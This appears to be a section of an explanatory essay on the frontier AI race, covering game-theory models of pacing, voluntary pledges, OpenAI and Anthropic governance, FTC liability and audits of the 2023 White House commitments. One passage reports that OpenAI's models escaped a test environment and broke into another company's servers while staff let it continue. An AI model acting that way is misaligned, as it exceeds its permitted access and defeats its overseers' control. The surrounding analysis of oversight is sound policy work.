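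Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies similar reasoning to a scenario with three frontier AI companies. The scenario runs from an AI that can automate AI engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, they get there in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. If one rule sets the same pace for all three, solely to maximise their combined value, they take 69 months and the risk is 6%. The risk is 53% when two companies race and 81% when four do. These figures are not forecasts, because the 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of competition to match an assumed racing speed.

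In the model, companies may want a much slower pace for purely selfish reasons if they can all adopt it together. Gan attributes about two-thirds of the difference in risk to the contest for the prize, and the rest to each company's disregard for the danger it creates for the others. A rule that requires more safety work but doesn't limit speed reduces the risk much less. If every company has to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the risk falls only from 75% to 54%, because the companies respond by racing harder.

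### Can selfish companies slow down without being forced to?

The two-company game has a single round, so neither company can respond to what the other does, but real companies watch each other for years. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any moment and see each other's progress. A safety threshold, which represents the level of progress that safety research can handle, rises steadily. A disaster is possible only while the more advanced company is above the threshold, and a disaster would permanently end both companies' profits.

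*Pacing* means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Whether the companies do this depends on four numbers. The first is *g*, the speed at which the threshold rises, as a fraction of the companies' top speed. The second is *α*, the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and the third is *β*, the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. The fourth is the *hazard*, the rate at which disaster occurs once a company is above the threshold. The hazard is constant in the simplest version of the model.

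- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the companies race, and no stable arrangement keeps them at the threshold.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable and a permanent race is not.
- Between those values both are stable, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do.

With *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, for example, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

A promise can make the most difference in the middle range. Each company can promise to keep pace with safety research as long as the other does, and to race forever if the other doesn't. This is a *conditional commitment*, unlike a *unilateral commitment*, which holds whatever rivals do. In this range, a company facing a rival that always races wouldn't find it worthwhile to slow down, because it would give up its lead for only a brief period of safety.

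Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. Concern for people outside the companies, which the model leaves out, would also help. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a company that can hide a new system until release can build a lead before its rival responds. The low range is discouraging because it includes a company that expects only a small risk of disaster and counts only its own profits, however many other people would die.

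At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and he replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes the exchange and studies a race between two companies, each of which would stop if it could rely on the other to stop. When trust is low, both race until disaster strikes, and when it is high, they almost always stop. At levels of trust in between, either can happen, and learning of a rival's decision sooner can at first make matters worse, because each company is tempted to let the other stop first.

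### Pledges with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models companies that can choose whether to sign a safety pledge and are penalized only if they break one. Companies meet in pairs, and over time they copy whichever strategy earns the most. The model has five strategies, whose names are simplified here.

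| Strategy | Signs? | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Careful signer | Yes | Careful if the rival signs, otherwise fast; never punishes |
| Enforcer | Yes | The same, but punishes a rival that signs and then cheats |
| Cheat | Yes | Always fast |
| Open racer | No | Always fast, and nobody may punish it |
| Careful outsider | No | Always careful |

An enforcer slows a cheat down, at some cost to its own speed. A regulator can do the punishing instead, with similar results.

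A company that goes fast and wins may then suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. If fast companies move *s* times as quickly as careful ones, going fast is better for the two companies combined when the risk of disaster is below 1 − 1/*s*. When the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), careful companies win without any help. Between these limits, the companies would do better if both were careful, but fast ones take over. With *s* = 1.5, the limits are about 33% and 78%.

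Pledges help most in the middle range. In the lower part of that range, companies that punish cheats take over, while further up, careful companies that haven't pledged do. But some cheats survive if punishing them slows the company that punishes as much as it slows the cheat.

When the risk is below 33%, punishing every fast company, whether or not it signed a pledge, can suppress fast development that would have made the companies better off. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Voluntary pledges avoid this problem because companies that don't sign can keep racing openly. This matters when a regulator can't tell how risky a technology is, because companies choose for themselves whether to pledge and nobody has to measure the risk.

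The two-company game shows why a company might sign a pledge to be careful. If the pledge takes effect only when both companies sign, and the penalty for breaking it is at least 38, each company gets 50 when both sign and 46 when either refuses. Signing is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than 4. If one company instead promises to be careful whether or not its rival signs, the rival has no such reason to sign, because it can refuse and get 88.

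But the case against blanket punishment doesn't apply to extinction. In the model, a disaster harms only the company that took the risk. If it also did a hundred times as much harm to outsiders as to that company, the 33% limit would fall to about 0.3%. Letting companies stay out of the pledge would then be a serious flaw, because one company racing openly could endanger everyone. Enforcers would add to the danger, because they respond to such a company by going fast themselves.

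### What people do in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paid volunteers played a similar game online in pairs. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and usually paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won a prize worth £2, but a winner who had chosen Unsafe might lose all their earnings from the game. The risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version, for a winner who had always chosen Unsafe, and proportionately lower for one who had chosen it less often.

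The 338 players in the main analysis chose Unsafe 58% of the time. The rate was 64% in the version with the lowest risk and 56% in the other two, so raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no difference, contrary to the researchers' prediction. In a simplified version of the game with 90% risk, the best strategy is to start with Safe and then copy the rival. Two sensible players would therefore stay safe throughout, but many people in the experiment still chose Unsafe.

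The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker, because the link between falling behind and unsafe choices was barely statistically significant in one of the two most detailed analyses and not significant in the other. The researchers looked for both patterns after their original predictions had failed, so both patterns need confirmation in a new experiment. The players also risked only their own small winnings, so we can't infer from the experiment how they would treat a danger to other people. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that language models playing the same game behave in more extreme ways than people do.

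### "If we stop, someone worse will lead"

A careful company can give an unselfish reason for racing. If it stops, a competitor that cares less about safety may take the lead. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, summarizes this argument as "if we don't build it, then they will" and disputes the view of the race that it assumes. Anthropic relied on the argument in 2026 when it weakened its promise to pause.

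A careful company can sometimes reduce the risk of disaster by competing, even if it makes its rival hurry somewhat. Suppose a company that leads unchallenged would run a 10% risk of disaster. A more careful company, with a risk of 6%, enters the race and expects to lead half the time. The total risk is now 3% plus half the rival's risk, which is an improvement as long as the rival's risk stays below 14%. This assumes that the rival would otherwise have led and that the newcomer is in fact safer.

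It also matters whether rivals would slow down in response. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that they should if one company can convincingly commit to a slower, safer approach. Gan finds that the response depends on the size of the prize. If one of three companies slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too when the prize is worth more than three times what each company keeps regardless of who wins, and speed up when it is worth less. In either case, Gan expects one company's restraint to achieve much less than a common rule. Even so, one careful company in the two-company game cuts the risk of disaster by two percentage points. If the disaster were extinction, that reduction would be worth the $160 trillion calculated earlier.

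The argument's main weakness is that every competitor can use it at once. Suppose each of two companies puts its own risk at 6% and the other's at 10%. At least one must be wrong, but both can be sincere, because each knows its own precautions in detail and sees little of its rival's. If the risk is actually 10% with either company alone and 15% when they race, then two well-meaning companies have raised it by five percentage points. Something like this may have happened already, since the founders of both OpenAI and Anthropic distrusted an existing company.

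*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two countries and calls a related problem the "Saviour's Trap". It arises when the countries differ in their beliefs about safety or in how much effort they have put into safety research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes the national version of the replacement argument: "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A Chinese company could make much the same argument about the United States.

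The harm from losing therefore matters as much as the chance of losing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also models two countries, and gives a player 1 for winning safely and 1 − *W* for losing safely. If *W* is small, a player has little reason to risk extinction to avoid second place. The replacement argument holds only if *W* is large or the rival is much more dangerous. People who use it should say which they mean, because the two claims require different evidence.

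A careful company can argue that if it stopped, a worse one would take over. That is at most a reason not to stop alone, because if every company stopped, none would take over. A company that accepts this argument should therefore support a limit that binds all its competitors. Amodei does now call for laws to govern the pace of AI, though he considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. Such support doesn't prove good intentions, since a common limit would also spare a company the cost of racing.

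### The race to the top

Amodei also describes a more hopeful kind of competition, a "Race to the Top" in which a company that behaves responsibly can make its rivals do the same. He doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. In his account, rivals can adopt the safety techniques the company publishes, and they copy its other practices because those practices attract talented people they also want to recruit. The company's published risk analyses also help the public oversee the whole industry.

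His evidence comes mostly from hiring. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom chose it because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes noticed something similar with customers and the media.

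This is plausible, since skilled AI researchers are scarce and companies compete hard for them. But it is the recollection of a chief executive with an obvious interest in the conclusion. He doesn't name the practices or the companies, and "more interested" could mean anything from asking a question to changing a policy. In the two-company game, the extra recruits and customers would have to be worth at least 38 to keep a company careful. They might easily justify a practice that sacrifices little, such as publishing test results, but it is much harder to believe that they would justify giving up the lead.

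Shared safety techniques have a similar limit. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the companies kept to the same speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. That reduction still supports Amodei, as does Fudenberg and Koh's finding that faster safety research makes pacing easier. But they also find that racing can remain stable however fast safety research becomes, so good techniques don't remove the need for some agreement about speed.

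Amodei admits to "a real tension" in the strategy. A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, he writes, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, though he accepts that the company has made many mistakes. In the example of the careful newcomer, the race to the top would tend to lower the rival's risk below 10%, and the faster race would tend to raise it towards 14% or beyond. The hiring stories are evidence only about the first effect, because a recruit can tell a rival company that its safety policy put them off but can't know how much testing it skipped because Anthropic was ahead.

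## Do mottoes, charters and company structure hold back the profit motive?

Google had the motto "Don't be evil" long before Amodei described a race to the top. Accounts differ on whether the engineer Amit Patel coined it in 1999 or Paul Buchheit, another early employee, suggested it a year or two later. In the early years it was on every white board in the company, according to a history of Google cited in WHYY's *Ex-Google workers sue company, saying it betrayed ‘Don’t Be Evil’ motto*.

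When Google sold shares to the public in 2004, its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, explained the motto in a letter to investors. They argued that shareholders would do better in the long run if Google did good things for the world, even if it gave up some short-term gains. This argument asks investors only to be patient, because it assumes that good conduct is profitable in the end. But a company that runs a small risk of human extinction may earn good profits every year until the catastrophe, with no later years in which its conduct could reduce them.

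Google also put the motto in its code of conduct. In 2018 it moved the motto from the preface to the last sentence, which led some reporters to think Google had removed it.

Three engineers tried to give the motto legal force. Google had fired them after they protested against its work with US Customs and Border Protection, and in 2021 they sued for breach of contract. ABA Journal's *Google violated its 'don’t be evil' code* reports their claim that the code of conduct had obliged them to protest. Their lawyer reasonably argued that if Google could fire people for violating the motto, "it must have meaning". But the engineers settled, so the court never decided whether the motto was legally binding. Even if they had won, the ruling would have protected only employees who object to a project and not the people it might harm.

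### What can a motto do without a court?

A motto can attract recruits. When OpenAI started in 2015, it promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit and to share its research. One of its founders, Wojciech Zaremba, told Wired that he had turned down "borderline crazy" offers, two to three times his market value, to join. The promise was less effective at restraining OpenAI. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote in a private email in January 2016, which OpenAI published eight years later, that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", but that it would be fine to stop later. OpenAI later stopped publishing the details of its main models.

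Staff can also hold a company to its stated values. Silicon UK's *Lawsuit By Former Google Staffers Cites ‘Don’t Be Evil’ Moto* recounts that in 2018 almost 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used AI to analyze drone footage, and some resigned. In response, Google gave up revenue by deciding not to renew the contract. It also published its AI Principles, in which it promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

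The promise lasted less than seven years. In February 2025 Google removed the list of forbidden uses from its principles. Demis Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika defended the change in a blog post, saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. This is the argument that someone worse will take over, applied to weapons. Google's staff had also lost some leverage by then. In 2024 the company had fired about 50 people over sit-ins against a contract with the Israeli government.

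A motto can also make bad conduct more embarrassing. In 2006 Google launched a Chinese search engine that left out results the government disliked, and critics quoted "Don't be evil" back at it. A year later Brin admitted that, "on a business level", the decision had been a net negative because it damaged Google's reputation in Europe and the United States. Yet Google kept censoring results until 2010, and stopped only after hackers in China broke into its systems.

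### OpenAI's promise to help a competitor

OpenAI made a much bolder promise in its Charter, published in April 2018. It would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI said it feared that the late stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a company that meant this promise would have no enmity towards a careful rival, and so no reason to cut safety to beat it.

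The Charter is vague about when the promise applies. It gives a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and leaves the rest to case-by-case agreements. It doesn't specify who estimates the chance or who judges whether a rival is safety-conscious, so in practice OpenAI decides both. This is a serious weakness because the companies most likely to meet the description are the ones OpenAI competes with for customers and staff. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026), the political communication scholar Dave Karpf judged that Anthropic was winning the AI race. An outsider could argue that the trigger was close to being met, but OpenAI could reply that Anthropic was not close to AGI, or not careful enough.

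OpenAI has never announced that it was acting on the clause. Its board did discuss a merger with Anthropic during the crisis of November 2023, but the companies did not merge.

The clause is still officially in force. When OpenAI reorganized in 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California made the new company adopt the Charter as its guiding principles. But *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigns to protect OpenAI's charitable mission, notes that the clause isn't legally binding because it isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm that it still meant to honor the promise and to say how it was preparing to do so.

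### Could OpenAI's board say no?

OpenAI began as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a commercial arm to raise money, capped the profits that investors could take, and left the non-profit's board in charge of everything. The directors' duty was to the mission, and they could dismiss the chief executive even if investors objected.

The board used this power on November 17, 2023, when it fired Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Many of them had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

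This was less clearly a fight about safety than people often assume. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust instead. Either way, the board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but couldn't make the dismissal last, because the staff could leave and take most of the company's value with them.

*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes a pattern that the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter see, in which directors who act to protect a company's mission bring about the opposite of what they wanted. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the license of the company's Israeli partner. Unilever lost billions in market value,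 overrode the directors, and gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent. Fried thinks the same thing happened to OpenAI's board when it tried to remove Altman, because he stayed and the directors and researchers most concerned about safety left. Two cases don't prove much, but they suggest that directors who use a veto to protect a mission may lose the power to use it again.

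#### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed removing its business entirely from the non-profit's control. The two attorneys general, who oversee charities, obtained 20 concessions before allowing a revised plan to proceed in October 2025. The table is based on a comparison by Not For Private Gain.

| | 2019–2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
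| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| What does the non-profit control? | The whole business | Nothing, beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Choice of directors; approval of safety and security decisions |
| Who governs AGI if OpenAI builds it? | The non-profit | The company | The company, subject to the controls above |
| What is the non-profit's financial stake? | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price rises tenfold |

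Safety decisions matter most for extinction-scale risk, and the non-profit kept real power over them. Its Safety and Security Committee can stop a release even if the model passes the company's own tests. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a 2026 court case that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and met no resistance. Those delays may well be restraint in the full sense, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models they affected, how long they lasted or what they cost.

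The committee's record looks weaker after July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had connected suspicious activity to the test weeks earlier and decided they didn't need to stop it. Not For Private Gain couldn't determine whether anyone had told the committee. It also found no sign that the committee, whose members are all part-time, had its own staff to oversee the company.

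Nearly all the non-profit's directors also sit on the company's board, so they mostly supervise themselves. Kolter and, since September 2026, Paul Christiano sit only on the non-profit's board, though Christiano attends the company's board as an observer without a vote. The non-profit also has a reason to prefer speed, because its right to extra shares lapses if the share price has not risen tenfold within 15 years.

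During the restructuring, Altman said OpenAI didn't want to be "a fully normal company" (Fortune, 2025), and it still isn't one. But its board could once put the mission first in every decision, and OpenAI gave that up largely because investors wanted a more normal company.

### What must a public benefit corporation do?

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both *public benefit corporations*, for-profit companies with a public purpose written into their founding documents. Their directors must balance that purpose with shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. In its prospectus, Anthropic gives its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

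The law does not say how much weight each should get. Directors need not put the public first, give up any particular amount of profit or refuse any particular risk. Delaware law, under which both companies are incorporated, protects any balancing decision that is informed and free of conflicts of interest, unless no sensible person would approve it. A public benefit corporation need only report on its progress to its shareholders every two years. OpenAI has to publish a report every year, but only because the attorneys general insisted.

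Only shareholders can sue a company for striking the wrong balance. In a listed company, they need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, that is about 24,100 shares. The directors owe no duty to strike the right balance to people who own no shares, however much the company endangers them. So the right to sue belongs to people who profit from the risk. A few shareholders might sue for the public's sake, but they would have to persuade a court that the directors' decision was indefensible.

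The legal form still helps directors who want to be careful. If they delay a product for the sake of humanity, shareholders will find it hard to argue that they broke their duty. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) called this status a bigger deal than "Don't be evil" and said it might lead some investors to pay less for the shares. Few seem to have been deterred, given the record size of the sale. Perhaps they liked the company enough to overlook the mission, or didn't expect the mission to cost them much.

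### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic added two further layers of control, which its 2026 prospectus sets out. The company has five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Share in profits? | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |
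| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

The trust has up to five members, none with a financial interest in Anthropic. It chooses four of the seven directors, and the founders use their Class F share to choose the other three. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together they own roughly a tenth of the company, so their voting power is about five times their ownership. The Class F share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in the founders' company for 90 days. If most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes follow those of the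 Class A shareholders.

This arrangement protects Anthropic well against impatient investors. If the founders want to delay a model at a loss of $50 billion, outside shareholders can sell their shares but can't vote them out. The arrangement offers much less protection if the founders want to go too fast. Karpf believes Amodei's concern about AI is genuine but "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei was not worried enough to put off selling shares.

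In that case the trust would have to act, and it has no direct say over AI models. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy. The trust can only appoint directors who might overrule or replace the chief executive. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, found nothing in the prospectus that requires managers to ask the board before they release a dangerous model.

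The four trustees in October 2026 were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz considers them a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. They are serious people, but they would need expert help to tell whether a model was hiding its goals.

#### Who can overrule the trust?

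Anthropic designed the trust so that stockholders could override it. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and calls this a "failsafe". The required majority was to grow as the technology became more powerful. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* concluded that the trust might have no power when it mattered. Fried regards the same feature as the design's main strength, because trustees who know that investors can remove them will push for safety without provoking a revolt like the one at OpenAI.

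A trust that investors can abolish may prevail in many small disputes, such as whether to spend another month on testing. But it will probably fail to make the company give up its lead, because investors have the most reason to abolish the trust when that lead is at stake.

The founders' share has since changed who holds that power. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to bring Altman back, whereas Anthropic's staff would have a vote. They might use it to defend a careful founder against bad trustees, but they also own shares, so the outcome would affect their own wealth.

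### When does a public claim become a liability?

A company that breaks a public promise usually hasn't broken a contract, but it may have deceived its customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. "Don't be evil" is probably too vague to count as such a claim. But if a company says it tests every model for dangerous abilities before release, that is specific enough to check against its records.

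In 2026 the FTC began to look at AI companies in this way. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the FTC demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* reports that later in October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the investigation could be costly and force it to change how it designs its models. The investigation does not establish that either company broke the law.

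Facebook's experience suggests how large the penalty for a broken promise might be. In 2012 it settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises by agreeing to an order to keep them. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order. The FTC can rarely fine a company for a first deceptive claim, so the large fine came only after the second offense. Even if the trillion-dollar company in the worked example were certain to pay $5 billion for launching early, its expected gain would fall only from $50 billion to $45 billion, and the highest extinction risk worth taking for the company would fall only from 5% to 4.5%.

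Legal liability also gives companies a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second safety framework to comply with California and European law, and it can face penalties in California for breaking it. OpenAI had committed to working with outside testers in its older, voluntary framework, but Not For Private Gain points out that in the new one it says only that it "may" seek outside input. Even talking about caution can create legal risk. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes a case in which four consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI down, citing the companies' own public statements as evidence.

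Deception law does little to restrain a company that is honest about the danger, as Anthropic was when it warned investors about existential risks. The FTC can also ban *unfair* practices, which are those likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. Consumers can't avoid extinction by switching chatbots, so much of the definition fits. But the FTC would have to convince a court that "likely" covers a 1% chance of killing everyone.

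## Have AI companies kept the safety pledges they made to governments?

A company can quietly rewrite its own charter, but the government may object if the company breaks a promise it made at the White House. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made such a promise on July 21, 2023 (ANSI, *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust*, 2023). Eight more companies followed in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple signed in July 2024.

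### What did the companies promise in 2023?

The pledge was three pages long and contained eight promises:

1. Test models by trying to make them misbehave (*red-teaming*), with both staff and outsiders, for risks that include weapons, hacking and models that copy themselves.
2. Share information about dangers with governments and other companies.
3. Protect *model weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model.
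4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws, usually through a *bug bounty*.
5. Help people recognize AI-made sound and images, for example with hidden watermarks.
6. Publish what models can and cannot do, which uses are appropriate, and the results of safety tests.
7. Do research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer, and help students, workers and citizens to understand it.

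*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the fullest study of whether the signatories kept their promises, makes the wording one of its main criticisms. The companies did not specify how much testing they would do or what evidence would show that they had kept a promise. Under the seventh promise, they committed only "generally" to things like protecting children. The first seven signatories also limited the pledge to models more powerful than any then available, so it did not cover a new model that only matched GPT-4. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one.

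*ChatGPT Performance Drifts, Apple Grapples With Generative AI*, an issue of the AI newsletter The Batch, similarly complained at the time that the companies and the White House could easily declare success without the companies doing much that was new. A more serious gap is that the companies promised to test their models but not to hold back a model that did badly.

### How well did they keep the promises?

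Wang and colleagues turned the pledge into 30 yes-or-no tests, each based on its exact words, and applied them to all 16 signatories. A company passed a test if documents it had published by December 31, 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 verdicts, and the whole team settled the rest. The team attributed the disagreements largely to the pledge's vague wording.

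On average, companies passed 53% of the tests. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). These six were also the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Among the other companies, IBM did best with 53% and Apple did worst with 13%.

The results for individual tests are more revealing.

| Test | Companies that passed, out of 16 |
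|---|---|
| Publishes what its model can do | 16 |
| Belongs to a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
| Publishes which uses of its model are inappropriate | 15 |
| Shares safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Tests for every kind of risk in the pledge | 2 |
| Gives its trust and safety team real resources or authority | 2 |
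| Has a program to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Supports efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

The companies mostly kept promises that were easy to keep and visible to the public. Describing what a model can do, for example, also advertises it. All 16 companies met the criterion on forum participation just by belonging to a consortium set up by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Far fewer took steps that would allow closer outside scrutiny or give safety staff the authority to delay or block a product.

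Cost doesn't explain everything, though. No company passed the test on helping citizens understand AI, even though doing so would have cost little and looked good. Bug bounties are also cheap, yet companies passed only 34% of the tests on them, and half the companies passed none. Perhaps companies dislike paying strangers to look for embarrassing faults. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that, a year after the first seven companies signed, Google, Microsoft and Meta all excluded important safety problems from their bounties, including *jailbreaks*, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules.

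The companies did worst on their pledge to protect model weights. On average they passed 17% of the tests for this pledge, and 11 of the 16 passed none. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but only 17% fits the individual companies' scores.) This pledge matters a good deal for extinction-scale risk because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.

The overall average is also slightly inflated. Half the companies made no models that produce sound or images, yet they passed all four tests on recognizing AI-made material. Without those 32 passes, the average would be 50%.

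### What could the audit have missed?

A company that failed a test may still have kept the promise. Only the sixth promise required companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it in detail. The 17% for protecting weights therefore mostly measures how little companies published about their security. Secrecy doesn't fully excuse the low figure, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each found something they could safely disclose. Still, an audit of public documents will tend to give higher scores for promises that companies keep in public view, regardless of what they actually do.

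Companies that signed later scored lower, but they also had less time to publish evidence. The first seven companies averaged 69%, the September group 45%, and Apple, which signed only five months before the cutoff, 13%. Because both of the earlier groups had more than 15 months, Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven did better because the pledge was closer to what they already did in their ordinary business.

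If they are right, many of the passes are not evidence that the pledge had any effect, because the companies would have done the same things without it. The study doesn't compare the signatories with companies that didn't sign, or their conduct before and after signing. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after any such pledge, companies report what they did for each promise, partly so that others can tell what changed. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its promises to its actions, although the company alone decides what to put there.

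The tests also show little about how well a company carried out its pledges. OpenAI passed all three tests on red-teaming, but in 2024 it rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o through in a week, according to a Washington Post report cited by Transformer. A whistleblower said that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe, adding "We basically failed at the process." Meta passed the test on protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. Wang and colleagues gave a company credit for helpful steps even when its other actions undermined those steps.

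The evidence is also two years old, and the companies have since improved on one point. At the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic let the government examine their models directly. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give American officials access to new models before release (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). This access is more valuable than another published policy because officials can find things that the company missed or would rather not mention. But outsiders can't easily judge how demanding the checks are, because the White House said in August that it would not publish its framework for vetting models before release (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

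### Did a deadline help?

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine had already signed the White House pledge, and some of those, such as Google and OpenAI, were among its first signatories. The newcomers included xAI, Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and Zhipu of China. The companies promised to manage risks better, be accountable for doing so, and tell outsiders enough about it.

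Each company promised to publish a frontier safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, which was much easier to check than anything in the 2023 pledge. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published theirs before they signed, so the promise required little of them. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the last days before the summit. xAI produced only a draft in time and promised a final version within three months, but took about six. Mistral was among the companies that had published no framework by the deadline.

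The rush just before the summit suggests that the deadline had some effect, and no one can show even that much for most of the 2023 promises. But publishing a framework is easier than following it when that means delaying a profitable model.

### Is keeping the promises enough?

Unlike Wang and colleagues, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development, grades companies on what independent experts think they should be doing, whether or not they have promised to do it. For the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, a panel of experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire.

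Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), DeepSeek and Alibaba each got a D or D−. No company got more than a D for existential safety, one of the six areas graded, which includes whether a company has a credible plan for keeping control of AI that is smarter than people.

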